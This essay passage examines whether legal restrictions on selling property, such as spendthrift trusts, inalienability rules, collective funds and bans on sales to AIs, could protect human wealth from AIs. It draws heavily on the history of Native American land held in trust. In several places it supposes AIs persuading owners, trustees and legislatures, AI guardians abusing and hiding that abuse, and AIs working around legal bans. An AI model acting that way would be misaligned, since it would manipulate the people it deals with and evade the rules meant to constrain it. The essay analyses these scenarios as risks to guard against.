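European consumer law lets buyers cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but not purchases whose price depends on movements in financial markets outside the seller's control. Otherwise buyers could keep the shares that rose and return the rest. The exception covers many of the assets that rentiers live on.

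A right to cancel also helps an owner only if she notices that she has made a bad deal. Most buyers of the 8 per cent structured note made no loss, so they would have seen no reason to cancel. The right would be most useful against large, sudden and public losses, and of little use against an adviser who took 1 per cent a year.

Voidable contracts would hurt AIs too. Salib and Goldstein's hope for peace between humans and AIs depends on contracts that both can trust. If humans could cancel whenever a deal turned out badly, AIs would gain less from trading with them. AIs might refuse long leases or loans, and human property would earn less. If it earned 3 per cent a year while AI property earned 5, the human share of wealth would fall from 90 per cent to less than 60 per cent in a century, even if nobody cheated.

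Businesses that need a binding contract with a minor usually ask for someone else's signature, and the person who signs also gets control. Jackie Coogan, the child star of Charlie Chaplin's *The Kid*, earned an estimated $3 million to $4 million as a boy in the 1920s and 1930s. His mother and stepfather spent most of it, and a child's earnings then legally belonged to his parents. When he sued in 1938, he recovered only $126,000. California passed a law the next year letting courts protect part of a child performer's pay, and the state now requires at least 15 per cent to go into a trust. A court can also approve a child's contract in advance, which takes away the child's right to cancel it.

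If humans had the legal status of minors, AIs would want the same assurance, and a guardian, a court or an approved AI would have to sign on the humans' behalf. A human guardian would understand the contract no better than the owner. An AI guardian could abuse its position as the Missouri taxi driver did, and hide the abuse better. The power to decide who needed a guardian would also be valuable, as it was when American officials judged which Native Americans were "competent" to sell their land.

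Minors can at least buy food. Under English law, a minor must pay a reasonable price for "necessaries". In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a tailor who had supplied an undergraduate with clothes, including eleven fancy waistcoats, lost his claim for payment because the undergraduate already had plenty of clothes. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* applies the same rule to adults who lack capacity, and defines necessary goods as those suited to a person's "condition in life" and actual requirements at the time. A court could apply such a rule to sales by AIs far smarter than the judge, because the prices of bread and bus tickets are public. It could not apply the rule to the sale of a private company, which has no public price. The owner would have to be bound by her own judgement, ask someone else's permission to sell, or keep the company.

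## Can wealth be made impossible to sign away?

If courts can't judge whether a sale is fair, the law can forbid the sale. An inalienability rule bars people from transferring an entitlement even if they want to, so they can't lose it to flattery or a clever contract. Such rules already cover votes, kidneys, state pensions and some family trusts. They protect people but also cost them money, and several have failed.

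### Three rules for one house

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sorts the ways law protects an entitlement into three kinds. All three can apply to the same house, owned in the paper's example by a fictional man called Taney.

- **Property rule.** Marshall wants to buy the house. He must offer a price that Taney accepts, and Taney can refuse any offer.
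- **Liability rule.** The government wants the land and uses its power of compulsory purchase. Taney has to give up the house for what a public body thinks it is worth, even if he would have asked for more.
- **Inalienability rule.** Taney is drunk or mentally incompetent. Nobody can buy the house from him at any price, even though he agrees to sell.

Most of the losses described so far happened under property rules, which let owners sell at any price they accept. Under a liability rule, an official sets the price instead of the owner. That would not have helped the farmer who sold his field to the railway buyer for $50,000. Compensation for compulsory purchase usually leaves out any value that the project itself adds, so he would have received about the same amount. Only the third rule, which forbids the sale, would have let him keep the field, but he would then have received no money for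 it.

### Reasons to forbid a willing sale

Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for such bans. A sale may hurt outsiders. If Taney sells to a polluter, hundreds of neighbours each lose a little, and they can't easily pool money to pay him not to sell. A sale may also distress people who see others sell themselves into slavery or risk becoming penniless. A ban can also enrich one group at another's expense, and Calabresi and Melamed warn that this may be the real motive behind kinder-sounding reasons.

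Two further reasons concern the seller's own good. Under "self paternalism", people limit their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens safely. Under true paternalism, other people decide they know better than Taney what is good for him.

Self-imposed locks suit some losses better than others. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling discusses acts, such as gambling or going on a spending binge, where a person's preferences at the time differ from their earlier ones. The widower who sent his savings to a new friend may fit, since he might have asked his bank a year earlier to block such a transfer. The farmer does not fit, because he was happy to sell both before and during the sale and changed his mind only when he heard about the railway. He would have wanted a lock only if he had known in advance that buyers would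 understand his land better than he did.

In *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983), Anthony Kronman argued that rules people call paternalistic have different justifications. A warranty that buyers can't waive may stop sellers from exploiting them. The ban on selling oneself into slavery protects a person's freedom to change her goals later. Cooling-off periods protect people who decide in the grip of a strong emotion. They would be of little use against an AI that persuaded an owner gently over three years, because the owner wouldn't be acting on a strong emotion.

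The law professor Duncan Kennedy went further, calling it a mistake to think that only a person's "incapacity" can justify protecting her from her own agreements. He based paternalism on empathy or love. On that view, a legislature could stop a healthy owner from signing away her wealth without first declaring her incompetent. But a test of capacity at least gives her something to dispute in court, and it is hard to see how she could challenge a restriction based on empathy or love.

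Two articles from 1985 disagree about how far bans on transferring property should go. Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* defends some bans as remedies for spillovers and coordination failures. One example is the American homestead laws, which gave settlers cheap land on condition that they lived on it and farmed it. Settlers gained from having neighbours, and speculators who left land empty would have reduced that benefit. She also points out that a rule need not ban every transfer. It can limit who may own something, require the owner to use it in a certain way, or allow gifts while forbidding sales, as the law does with kidneys.

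Richard Epstein's *Why Restrain Alienation?* accepts bans on sales mainly where the sales harm outsiders or exhaust a shared resource such as fish or game. Otherwise, he argues, a voluntary sale usually moves property to someone who values it more, and a ban prevents that gain. His argument is strong for ordinary sales between people who understand what they are selling, but it assumes that sellers can judge their own gain, and an owner facing a superhuman buyer might be unable to. Rose-Ackerman's argument applies even if owners can judge their gain. Each person might sensibly sell land to AIs at a good price, but humans as a group might still regret having sold nearly all of it.

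### How a spendthrift trust works

The best-developed way to stop people from signing away private wealth is the spendthrift trust. The beneficiary cannot sell or pledge their interest in the trust, and creditors generally cannot reach the money until the trustee pays it out. The leading American case is *Broadway National Bank v. Adams*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1882. A man had left $75,000 in his will to trustees, who were to invest it and pay the income twice a year to his brother, Charles Adams, for life. The will barred Charles from signing away the income in advance and his creditors from interfering with it. Charles owed money to a bank, which asked the court to give it the income.

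The bank lost. Chief Justice Morton reasoned that the dead man had owned the money outright and could give his brother Charles as much or as little as he liked. He had given Charles only the right to receive each payment, and creditors "cannot enlarge the gift". Nobody had deceived the creditors either, because anyone could read the will in the public records before lending to him.

The trustees of such a trust hold legal title to the $75,000 and can sell one investment and buy another. Charles owns each payment outright once it reaches him and can spend it, gamble it or give it away, but he cannot transfer his right to future payments. If he sells that right for a lump sum, the trustee ignores the sale and keeps paying him, as Hirsch (1995) explains in *Spendthrift Trusts and Public Policy*. Many courts still let the buyer sue the beneficiary for breach of contract and collect from whatever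 else he owns. Creditors can also seize the income once it has been paid, if they can find it. Hirsch describes a trustee making it harder to find by paying each month's income into a different bank.

English courts refused to enforce such locks, and in *Wemyss v. White* (1893) the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said that Massachusetts had rejected the English rule. Hirsch thinks the American rule spread largely through "chance and confusion". The US Supreme Court approved it in passing in 1875, relying on cases from Pennsylvania. That state had protected trusts from creditors only because it lacked the kind of court that could reach them. Influential textbooks then repeated what the Court had said. The legal historian Joshua Getzler finds it paradoxical that republican America ended up with a more dynastic law of property than England.

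John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, strongly opposed spendthrift trusts. In *Restraints on the Alienation of Property* he argued that a man who has an estate to live on should have an estate to pay his debts with. He thought the trusts would create a privileged class who could speculate and cheat while their inherited income stayed out of their creditors' reach. That objection concerns harm to other people, such as a shopkeeper whom the beneficiary never pays. Gray also objected that the trusts kept grown men in the position of schoolboys all their lives, which applies to any restriction on an adult's control of her own wealth, including one that protects her from AIs.

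American law has since met Gray part of the way. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that most states have adopted in some form, enforces a spendthrift clause only if it stops the beneficiary from selling her interest as well as stopping her creditors from taking it. Three groups can get through the clause:

- children, spouses and former spouses to whom a court has awarded support
- people who provided services to protect the beneficiary's interest in the trust, such as her lawyer
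- state and federal governments, where a statute says so

Creditors can also claim a payment that the trustee should already have made. The Code makes no exception for people the beneficiary has injured, so a reckless driver can leave a victim unpaid and keep receiving income from the trust.

Owners who fear AIs would mostly want to lock up their own money, which the law has allowed much less readily. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court left the question open in Charles Adams's case, and American courts cite its decision in *Pacific National Bank v. Windram* for the rule that people can't put their own property in trust for themselves and keep it from their creditors. In 1995 Hirsch found no state that let people create spendthrift trusts for themselves. Alaska changed its law in 1997, and about twenty states now allow some version. Even these trusts may offer weak protection. Under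 the Uniform Trust Code, the founder and all the beneficiaries can generally agree to end a trust, so a woman who founded a trust and is its only beneficiary can generally end it alone. Anyone who could persuade her to sell her house could presumably persuade her to end the trust.

### Locks for millions of people

Two American legal restrictions protect far more people than family trusts do. One is ERISA, the retirement-plan law, which requires pension plans to forbid workers from assigning their benefits to anyone else. The main exception lets a court divide a pension in a divorce. The rule protects even workers who steal. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to let a union take Curtis Guidry's pension to recover money he had embezzled from it.

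The protection ends when money leaves the plan. A worker who leaves a job can usually take the money out of a 401(k) account, pay the tax and spend the rest. Yanwen Wang, Muxin Zhai and John Lynch found in 2023 that about 41 per cent of the departing employees they studied cashed out at least some of their savings. Most of these people had not been deceived. The withdrawals show how much money people take out when a change of employer allows it.

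Social Security is harder to sign away. A retired American can't sell or pledge her future benefits, and ordinary creditors can't seize them, although the government can take part of them for taxes or child support. No company can buy the rest of her pension for a lump sum, however persuasive its chatbot. But she is much less protected against Congress, because she doesn't own the pension as she owns a flat. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court let the government stop paying Ephram Nestor, whom it had deported because he had once been a Communist. The Court held that workers have no accrued property right in their benefits, since Congress must be free to change the system.

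### Baltimore: a lock with a judge holding the key

Many children who grew up in Baltimore's older rented houses swallowed dust and flakes of lead paint, which damages the developing brain. Some won compensation as structured settlements, which pay a monthly sum for decades so that an injured person can't spend everything at 18. Federal tax rules reinforce this by requiring that the recipient be unable to speed up the payments. Companies still buy the payments for cash. Since 2002, federal law has put a heavy tax on any company that buys them without court approval, and state laws allow a judge to approve a sale only if it is in the seller's best interest.

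In August 2015 Terrence McCoy reported in the Washington Post that a young woman called Rose had sold 420 monthly payments, due between 2017 and 2052, to a company named Access Funding. The payments totaled about $574,000 and were worth roughly $338,000 at the time. She received less than $63,000, under a fifth of their value. Across its Maryland deals with victims of lead paint, the company offered about a third of what the payments were worth, and judges approved most of the sales.

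Restrictions on selling her settlement, a judge and an adviser all failed to protect Rose. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Access Funding in 2016, alleging that the supposedly independent lawyer who advised nearly all the sellers was paid by the company and gave them almost no advice. The defendants eventually settled. Maryland tightened its rules in 2016, requiring companies that buy settlements to register with the state.

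Anybody with a calculator could have seen that $63,000 was a terrible price for payments worth $338,000. The judges had that information and the power to refuse, so the buyer didn't need superhuman skill to get the deals approved. It was enough that the court was overworked and heard only from one side's lawyers and a seller who said she agreed. A judge with the same power would probably do worse against an AI that could also make the price look fair.

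Some people have good reasons to sell. A man about to lose his home may be right to swap ten years of settlement payments for cash today, even at a discount. If no court could approve the sale, he would be homeless despite being owed years of payments. But an exception for emergencies will attract buyers who are good at finding cases that qualify.

### Strict settlement: a lock on the wrong asset

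England's landed families wanted to stop heirs from selling the estate, and from the seventeenth century most used strict settlement. The deed gave the father the land for his lifetime only, with the eldest son to inherit after him. The father could live on the rents but couldn't sell. The law did not let this restriction last for ever, and once the son turned 21, he and his father could end it together. Usually the father instead offered the son an allowance to sign a new settlement that gave the son only a lifetime interest too, and sons with no other money tended to accept.

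This kept many estates whole for two centuries, despite reckless or foolish heirs who would otherwise have sold them. It also kept the families' wealth in land, even when railways and factories began to earn more than fields. A landowner under settlement could not sell a farm to buy railway shares unless the deed gave a power of sale or he obtained a private Act of Parliament or, later, permission from a court. He could often borrow to pay his daughters' dowries and his younger sons' portions, so the estate built up debts that he could not freely sell land to repay.

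The Settled Land Act 1882 let the person with the lifetime interest sell the land, although the main house had extra protection. The money went to trustees or the court and stayed under the same family terms, so the seller still couldn't spend it. Families could now change what they owned without losing their protection against a bad heir. But farm rents had already been falling for several years, and the best time to sell had passed.

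Settlement caused only part of the landowners' decline. Many of them liked land, and some who could have sold did not. But the trustees of Charles Adams's spendthrift trust could always sell. Tying up a sum of money while leaving trustees free to change the investments avoids the worst problem of tying up a particular piece of land.

### What a lock costs

Even the better design has drawbacks. The first is that owners of locked wealth find it hard to borrow, for example to start a business or repair a roof. A lender wants collateral that it can take if the borrower doesn't pay, and it can't take what the borrower can't transfer. This is a familiar problem on land that the United States holds in trust for Native Americans. The same restriction also prevents owners from losing locked wealth by pledging it for a foolish loan.

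Locks may also lower returns, because trustees charge fees and tend to be cautious. Whether this is worth paying depends on how often owners would otherwise ruin themselves. Suppose that without a lock some owners lose everything each year in a single bad deal, and that a lock prevents this but cuts returns by 1 percentage point. After a century, locked owners have about 37 per cent of what they would have had at the full return. Unlocked owners as a group compare like this:

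| Owners ruined each year without a lock | Wealth left to unlocked owners after 100 years | Wealth left to locked owners |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

The last row is close to the FTC's highest estimate of what older Americans lose to fraud. At today's rates of loss, putting an expensive lock on everyone's wealth would therefore destroy far more than it saved. The group would gain only if AIs made ruin more than ten times as common. An individual might want a lock at a lower rate of ruin, since she would rather be sure of keeping 37 per cent than run a small risk of having nothing.

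Someone also has to control the wealth. A spendthrift trust protects the beneficiary from her own decisions by putting a trustee in charge, but she can lose money to the trustee instead, despite the trustee's legal duties of loyalty and care.

The last weakness is political, because a legislature can undo a lock. English courts disliked locks but made one exception, for married women. A father could leave property to his daughter separately from her husband, but until the 1790s nothing stopped the husband from bullying or coaxing her into signing it over. Lawyers then began to add a clause that stopped her from selling or pledging her future income while she was married, to protect her from persuasion by someone she trusted. In 1949 Edwina Mountbatten, a rich heiress whose income was tied up in this way, asked Parliament to release her, and Parliament abolished the restraint for everyone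 with one ordinary statute. The repeal was probably right, since by then wives had full rights over their own property and most people saw the clause as an insult.

### Human holdings among AIs

None of these writers proposes locks to protect human wealth from AIs. The three designs below apply their ideas to a case they did not consider.

**Individual trusts.** Each person's savings could go into a spendthrift trust that holds a broad index fund. The beneficiary could not sign away the capital, so the most she could be persuaded to give up in any year would be that year's income, or 4 per cent of the capital if the trust paid out at that rate. The trustee would need little skill, since the deed could name the fund.

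She could still spend every payment badly. A trust with more freedom to invest would also have to trade with AIs, which would then try to outwit or persuade the trustee. The lock also protects only her capital, not her share of all wealth. Suppose all human wealth sits in trusts that stay locked, earn 5 per cent and pay out 4, while AIs earn 5 per cent and reinvest everything. By the share formula, humans would go from 90 per cent of all wealth to 14 per cent in a century.

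**A collective fund.** Alaska's voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, and the state constitution sends it at least a quarter of the royalties from oil and other minerals. It holds more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 per resident, but residents have no individual shares to sell. Every resident who qualifies, including children, receives a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

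The alternative is to hand out the shares, and Russia tried that in 1992. The government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people immediately sold their vouchers for about $4 to $20 each, and others put them into investment funds that collapsed. The buyers were cleverer, better informed or less desperate for cash than the sellers, and a few of them ended up with much of Russian industry. People can't lose their stake this way in a fund like Alaska's, because it gives them no shares to sell.

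The dividend depends on politics instead. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature decides each year how to spend the earnings. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for dividends during a budget crisis, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could. In Assadi's account, fear holds back the other forty-nine states, but it did not protect Alaskans from their own government, which could cut the dividend without taking anybody's property.

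AIs that wanted the money would have to persuade one legislature or one board of managers instead of 700,000 residents. In the experiments that compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers, most of the AI's effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026. Requiring two votes, at least a year apart, to approve any withdrawal of principal would therefore make a single round of persuasion much less useful, but it would not stop an AI that kept talking to voters for the whole year.

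**A ban on sales to non-humans.** A law could let humans sell land or shares to each other but not to AIs. Rose-Ackerman describes rules of this kind, which limit who may own something, and some American states already restrict foreign ownership of farmland. The ban would address the worry that each sale could make sense for the seller while all of them together leave humans with little. Humans would keep title to the protected assets however good the AIs were at bargaining.

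Even if the law barred AIs from buying land, they might still gain control of it. An AI that wanted a field could take a 99-year lease, lend money to a human who bought it on the AI's instructions, or buy a company that owned it. The law would have to forbid each of these, and an AI would be better at finding other workarounds than the people drafting the law. Humans would also lose their richest customers. If AIs would pay $400,000 for a field and humans only $50,000, the ban would cost the seller $350,000, and part of that would go to the human who bought the field cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed's warning applies to that buyer, who would have good reason to defend the ban as protecting humanity.

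The ban also wouldn't cover money. Humans would still buy medicine, entertainment and advice from AIs, and could spend most of their income on them. The ban would weaken Assadi's proposal too, because AIs barred from owning the most valuable kinds of property would have less reason to defend anyone's title.

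## What happened to Native American property under trust and guardianship?

Nobody has yet tried to protect human wealth from AIs by restricting its sale, but the United States has restricted sales of Native American land for more than two centuries. At different times it used a ban on unapproved sales, a temporary trust, court-appointed guardians and a jointly owned oil fund. Native Americans lost property under all four, usually because officials ignored the rules, changed them or abused the power the rules gave them.

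### The Oneida and the 1790 rule

In July 1790, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to regulate trade and intercourse with the Indian tribes*. Section 4 voided any sale of land by Native Americans unless it was made "at some public treaty, held under the authority of the United States". A speculator could no longer get a valid deed by bribing a chief. But the rule also let the federal government control who could buy, and owners with few permitted buyers rarely get a good price. Nichols argues in *Theft Is Property* that American law in the early nineteenth century dispossessed Native peoples by giving them a form of property that amounted to a "right only to sell".

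The Oneida fought beside the colonists in the Revolutionary War, and in 1784 the United States promised that their land would be secure. By 1788 they had sold most of it to New York and kept about 300,000 acres. In 1795 the state began trying to buy the rest. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1985 that the Secretary of War had warned two successive governors that federal commissioners had to supervise any purchase, but the state ignored him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sherrill v. Oneida* brief, New York bought about 100,000 acres for some $3,000 a year, or three cents an acre annually, and resold them for much more. By 1846 the Oneida had only a few hundred acres left in the state.

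The 1795 sale was void from the start because federal law clearly forbade it, but the federal government didn't enforce that law against New York, and nobody made the state give the land back. The Oneida sued in 1970 over a part that two counties occupied, and asked for two years' rent. The trial court awarded them $16,694 plus interest. In 1985 the Supreme Court agreed that they could still sue after 175 years, but left open whether they had waited too long. In 2005 it cited the long delay when it ruled that they owed local taxes on land they had bought back. A lower court later dismissed their larger land claims for the same reason.

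### Allotment

Until the 1880s, most reservation land belonged to tribes as a whole. Some tribes had their own strict rules against transferring land. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that Cherokee and Creek authorities executed several prominent leaders for selling land without permission.

The General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act, let the president break up reservations into individual plots, usually of 160 acres for the head of a household. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years. During that time the owner could use the land but needed federal approval to sell or lease it. After that, the owner would have full ownership, called fee simple. The government treated the remaining land as "surplus" and opened much of it to settlers. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* says that on many reservations the "surplus" included the most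 productive land.

FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page for federal staff, and the Native Land Information System's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* trace most of the losses to "surplus" land. The table combines their figures with government estimates from the 1930s, and all the figures are rough.

| | Million acres |
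|---|---|
| Native American land in 1887 | 138 |
| "Surplus" land and other land given up to the government | about 60 |
| Land lost after the owner received full title, through sale, unpaid tax or fraud | about 23 |
| Individual plots sold while still in trust, with officials' approval | 3 to 4 |
| Native American land in 1934 | 48 to 52 |

Most of the 60 million acres were seized. Many tribes signed agreements to give up land, but they had little choice. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa and Comanche could lose no more land unless three-quarters of their adult men consented. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break the treaty.

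The loss of the other 27 million acres or so was closer to loss without seizure. The government allotted roughly 40 million acres to individuals, and within 47 years they or their heirs had lost about two-thirds of that land. They lost a little over 2 per cent a year, about the same rate as the 2 per cent disadvantage in the table of human shares. The acreage overstates the loss of wealth, because many sellers received some money. But some owners lost their land without making any decision that could have been a mistake.

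### The danger of being called competent

The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for any owner he judged "competent". In *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, Dippel and Frye (2019) describe the policy as partly a reward, in which households earned full title by proving their competence. But officials also gave full title to people who had not asked for it. In 1917 the Indian Office began releasing most adults with less than half Native ancestry from the trust, and it issued about 17,000 full titles in the next three years.

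Full title made the land taxable. Many owners could not afford seed and equipment, let alone property tax, and the county could auction their land if they did not pay. The lawyer Stephen Pevar told HowStuffWorks that white buyers were "literally waiting in line" for land to be forfeited. An owner could lose her farm this way without signing anything, because an official had judged her able to manage her own affairs and given her full title. In 1927 Congress let the government cancel titles issued without the owner's consent, but only if the owner had not sold or mortgaged the land.

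Officials often used ancestry in place of any test of ability, such as whether an owner knew what her timber was worth. At the White Earth Reservation in Minnesota, Congress lifted the restrictions in 1906 for adults of mixed ancestry, and lumber companies and speculators quickly bought their land. A long legal fight followed over who counted as mixed. Anthropologists examined people's hair and scratched their chests to see how red the skin became. In 1914 the Supreme Court ruled that any amount of white ancestry was enough, which made many of the purchases valid.

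### The Osage headrights

In Oklahoma in the 1920s, outsiders profited as much from Osage people being labeled "incompetent" as outsiders had from people being labeled "competent" at White Earth. The Osage had negotiated unusually good terms in their 1906 allotment law. They divided nearly all the land among 2,229 members, leaving no large surplus for settlers, and the tribe kept the oil and gas underneath in common. Each member received a headright, an equal share of the income. In 1923 oil brought in about $30 million, or more than $13,000 per headright, when many American families lived on less than $2,000 a year.

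An Osage without a certificate of competency could not sell a headright. County courts appointed guardians for those they considered incompetent, which in practice usually meant people of full Osage ancestry. The guardians were mostly local white lawyers and businessmen. A 1921 law also limited adults without certificates to $1,000 a quarter. Guardians decided what their wards could buy, and from whom. One guardian bought a car for $250 and resold it to his ward for $1,250, a kind of deal that the rule against self-dealing has forbidden since the eighteenth century. A government study later estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million from Osage accounts before 1925.

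Others murdered Osage people for their wealth. The law barred many Osage from selling their headrights but allowed anyone, including a white spouse, to inherit them. Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman, had married Ernest Burkhart, the nephew of a rich cattleman named William Hale. Between 1921 and 1923, somebody shot and killed one of her sisters, her mother died, probably of poison, and a bomb killed another sister and that sister's husband. These deaths brought more of the family's headrights to Mollie, and Ernest stood to inherit from her. He eventually pleaded guilty over the bombing. A jury convicted Hale of murdering an Osage man, Henry Roan, whose life he had insured for $25,000. At least two dozen Osage died violently or suspiciously in those years, and investigators never solved many of the cases.

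In 1925 Congress barred people who were not Native American from inheriting headrights from Osage of half or more Native ancestry, and barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting from the victim. The original law had made headrights nearly impossible to buy, so killing an owner and inheriting the headright became one of the surest ways to get one. Any trust that prevents humans from signing away their capital would need a similar rule about who may inherit that capital.

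### A trustee without accounts

Elsewhere, the federal government itself was the trustee. It leased out individual owners' plots for grazing, logging and drilling, collected the money and was supposed to credit it to their accounts. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in 1996 on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders. She asked for an accounting of what the government had received and paid out, which any beneficiary can demand from a trustee.

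The government could not provide an accounting. In 1999 the judge, Royce Lamberth, held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce documents, and later that year he found that the government had breached its duties as trustee. Treasury staff destroyed 162 boxes of potentially relevant records during the case. In 2008 another judge concluded that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend. He awarded the account holders $455.6 million of the roughly $47 billion they had asked for, but an appeals court overturned the award. The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the deal a year later. About $1.5 billion went to account holders, and most of the rest was for buying small shares of land and returning them to tribes.

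No one ever established how much was missing, and the highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest. Many account holders in the Cobell case couldn't tell whether a cheque for $30 should have been for $300, because the trustee that paid them also kept the only records. The client in the earlier example of a hidden skim could at least compare her returns with an index. The government didn't need any special skill to lose track of the money, because it kept careless books for a century and nobody outside it had checked them.

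### What it costs when nobody can sell

Congress ended allotment in 1934 and kept the remaining individual plots in trust indefinitely. This largely stopped the losses, and about 56 million acres are in trust for tribes and individuals today. But it also kept millions of acres under a form of ownership that made the land harder to use with each generation.

In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, a brief on their research, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2021) point out that owners can have "perfectly secure" titles and still be unable to transfer their land. Such owners also have trouble borrowing, which leaves them with less money to invest in the land. An earlier draft, *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2019), adds that the first owner's heirs must agree almost unanimously before anyone can sell the land or change its use. If each owner has four heirs, a plot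 has 64 owners after three generations.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997) explains why ownership splintered among so many people. Many owners died without wills, the restrictions made it hard to sell a small share, and keeping one cost nothing because the land was exempt from property tax. By the 1960s about half of all individual trust land had several owners. An earlier case described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners that earned $1,080 a year. The smallest share entitled its holder to one cent every 177 years, and the government estimated that administering the tract cost $17,560 a year.

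Congress tried to reverse this splitting of ownership in 1983 by giving the smallest shares to the tribe when an owner died, without compensation. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1987 and rejected a revised version in the *Youpee* case ten years later. William Youpee had left each of his shares, worth $1,239 altogether, to a single descendant, so his will would not have split them further. The Court held that Congress could not take away nearly all of an owner's power to pass on property. Restrictions on sales had caused much of the splitting, and the Court's rulings on inheritance made it harder to reverse.

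Some families had received full title before 1934 and others had not, so Dippel, Frye and Leonard could compare neighbouring plots. Using satellite images, they found that land with full title was more developed and more heavily farmed than land in trust. They traced the effects for up to eight decades, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2023). The comparison isn't perfect, since officials may have released the better plots first. It also measures how people use the land, not who benefits, and much of the land that left trust now belongs to people who are not Native American.

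Whether trust status left the original families better off depends on what they would have got for the land. Suppose trust status cuts the income from land by a third. Families that kept everything in trust would have two-thirds of the full income. If families that could sell lost two-thirds of their acres, as happened under allotment, they would have one-third of the full income plus any income from the sale money. Trust status leaves the families better off unless buyers paid, on average, at least half of what the land was worth. Families that lost land to unpaid tax often received almost nothing, so trust status would have been worth having for them even if it greatly reduced their income.

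Shared ownership can be worse without restrictions on sale. VoxEU cites a 1980 estimate that about half of Black-owned land in the rural American South was heirs' property, which relatives own jointly because nobody formally divided it. Any co-owner could usually ask a court to sell the whole farm. Speculators bought a small share from a distant cousin, forced a sale and then bought the farm cheaply at auction.

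### How much this says about AI

Native Americans lost their land mostly because they lacked money, political power and fair treatment in court, not because they were less intelligent than the buyers. The Cherokee, Choctaw and other nations in what became Oklahoma ran large cattle ranches and many small farms before Congress broke up their land. Neither an absolute nor a relative test of capacity would explain who lost land, because officials sorted people largely by ancestry and the findings of competence suited people who wanted the owners' property. About two-thirds of the loss came from laws and agreements that tribes had little power to refuse.

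The history is therefore weak evidence about what a much cleverer counterparty could take in fair bargaining. It is better evidence about legal restrictions on selling property, because it shows who controls them when the owner doesn't. If a law barred people from selling property to AIs until an official certified the owners as competent, anyone who wanted that property would have a reason to influence who got certified.

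In the 1830s, President Andrew Jackson drove the Cherokee and other nations from their land in the Southeast despite treaties. Assadi thinks that taking all of it was probably not in the United States' own interest. He argues that Jefferson's plan to shrink their holdings through better farming had been working, and that Jackson abandoned it out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. In his account, other tribes then had good reason to distrust American offers, and the wars that followed were longer and more expensive. If he is right, the case supports his argument that expropriation usually leaves the strong worse off.

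Filan objected in their conversation that Jefferson's plan was also a partial expropriation. Assadi accepted this, called the plan a "semi-coerced sale", and agreed that it was economically rational, though not that it was just. So a stronger party may do best by taking most of a weaker party's property gradually, through signed agreements, while leaving enough to avoid a war.

Allotment adds to the objection. By 1887 the wars were nearly over, so Congress risked little by breaking its promises to the tribes. Taking their land also didn't frighten other owners, although Assadi's theory predicts that it would. Settlers rushed to buy the land, built farms and trusted the courts to protect their new titles, even though the government had just shown how easily it could cancel old ones. They saw Native Americans as a separate kind of owner, so what happened to the tribes didn't make them fear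 for their own property.
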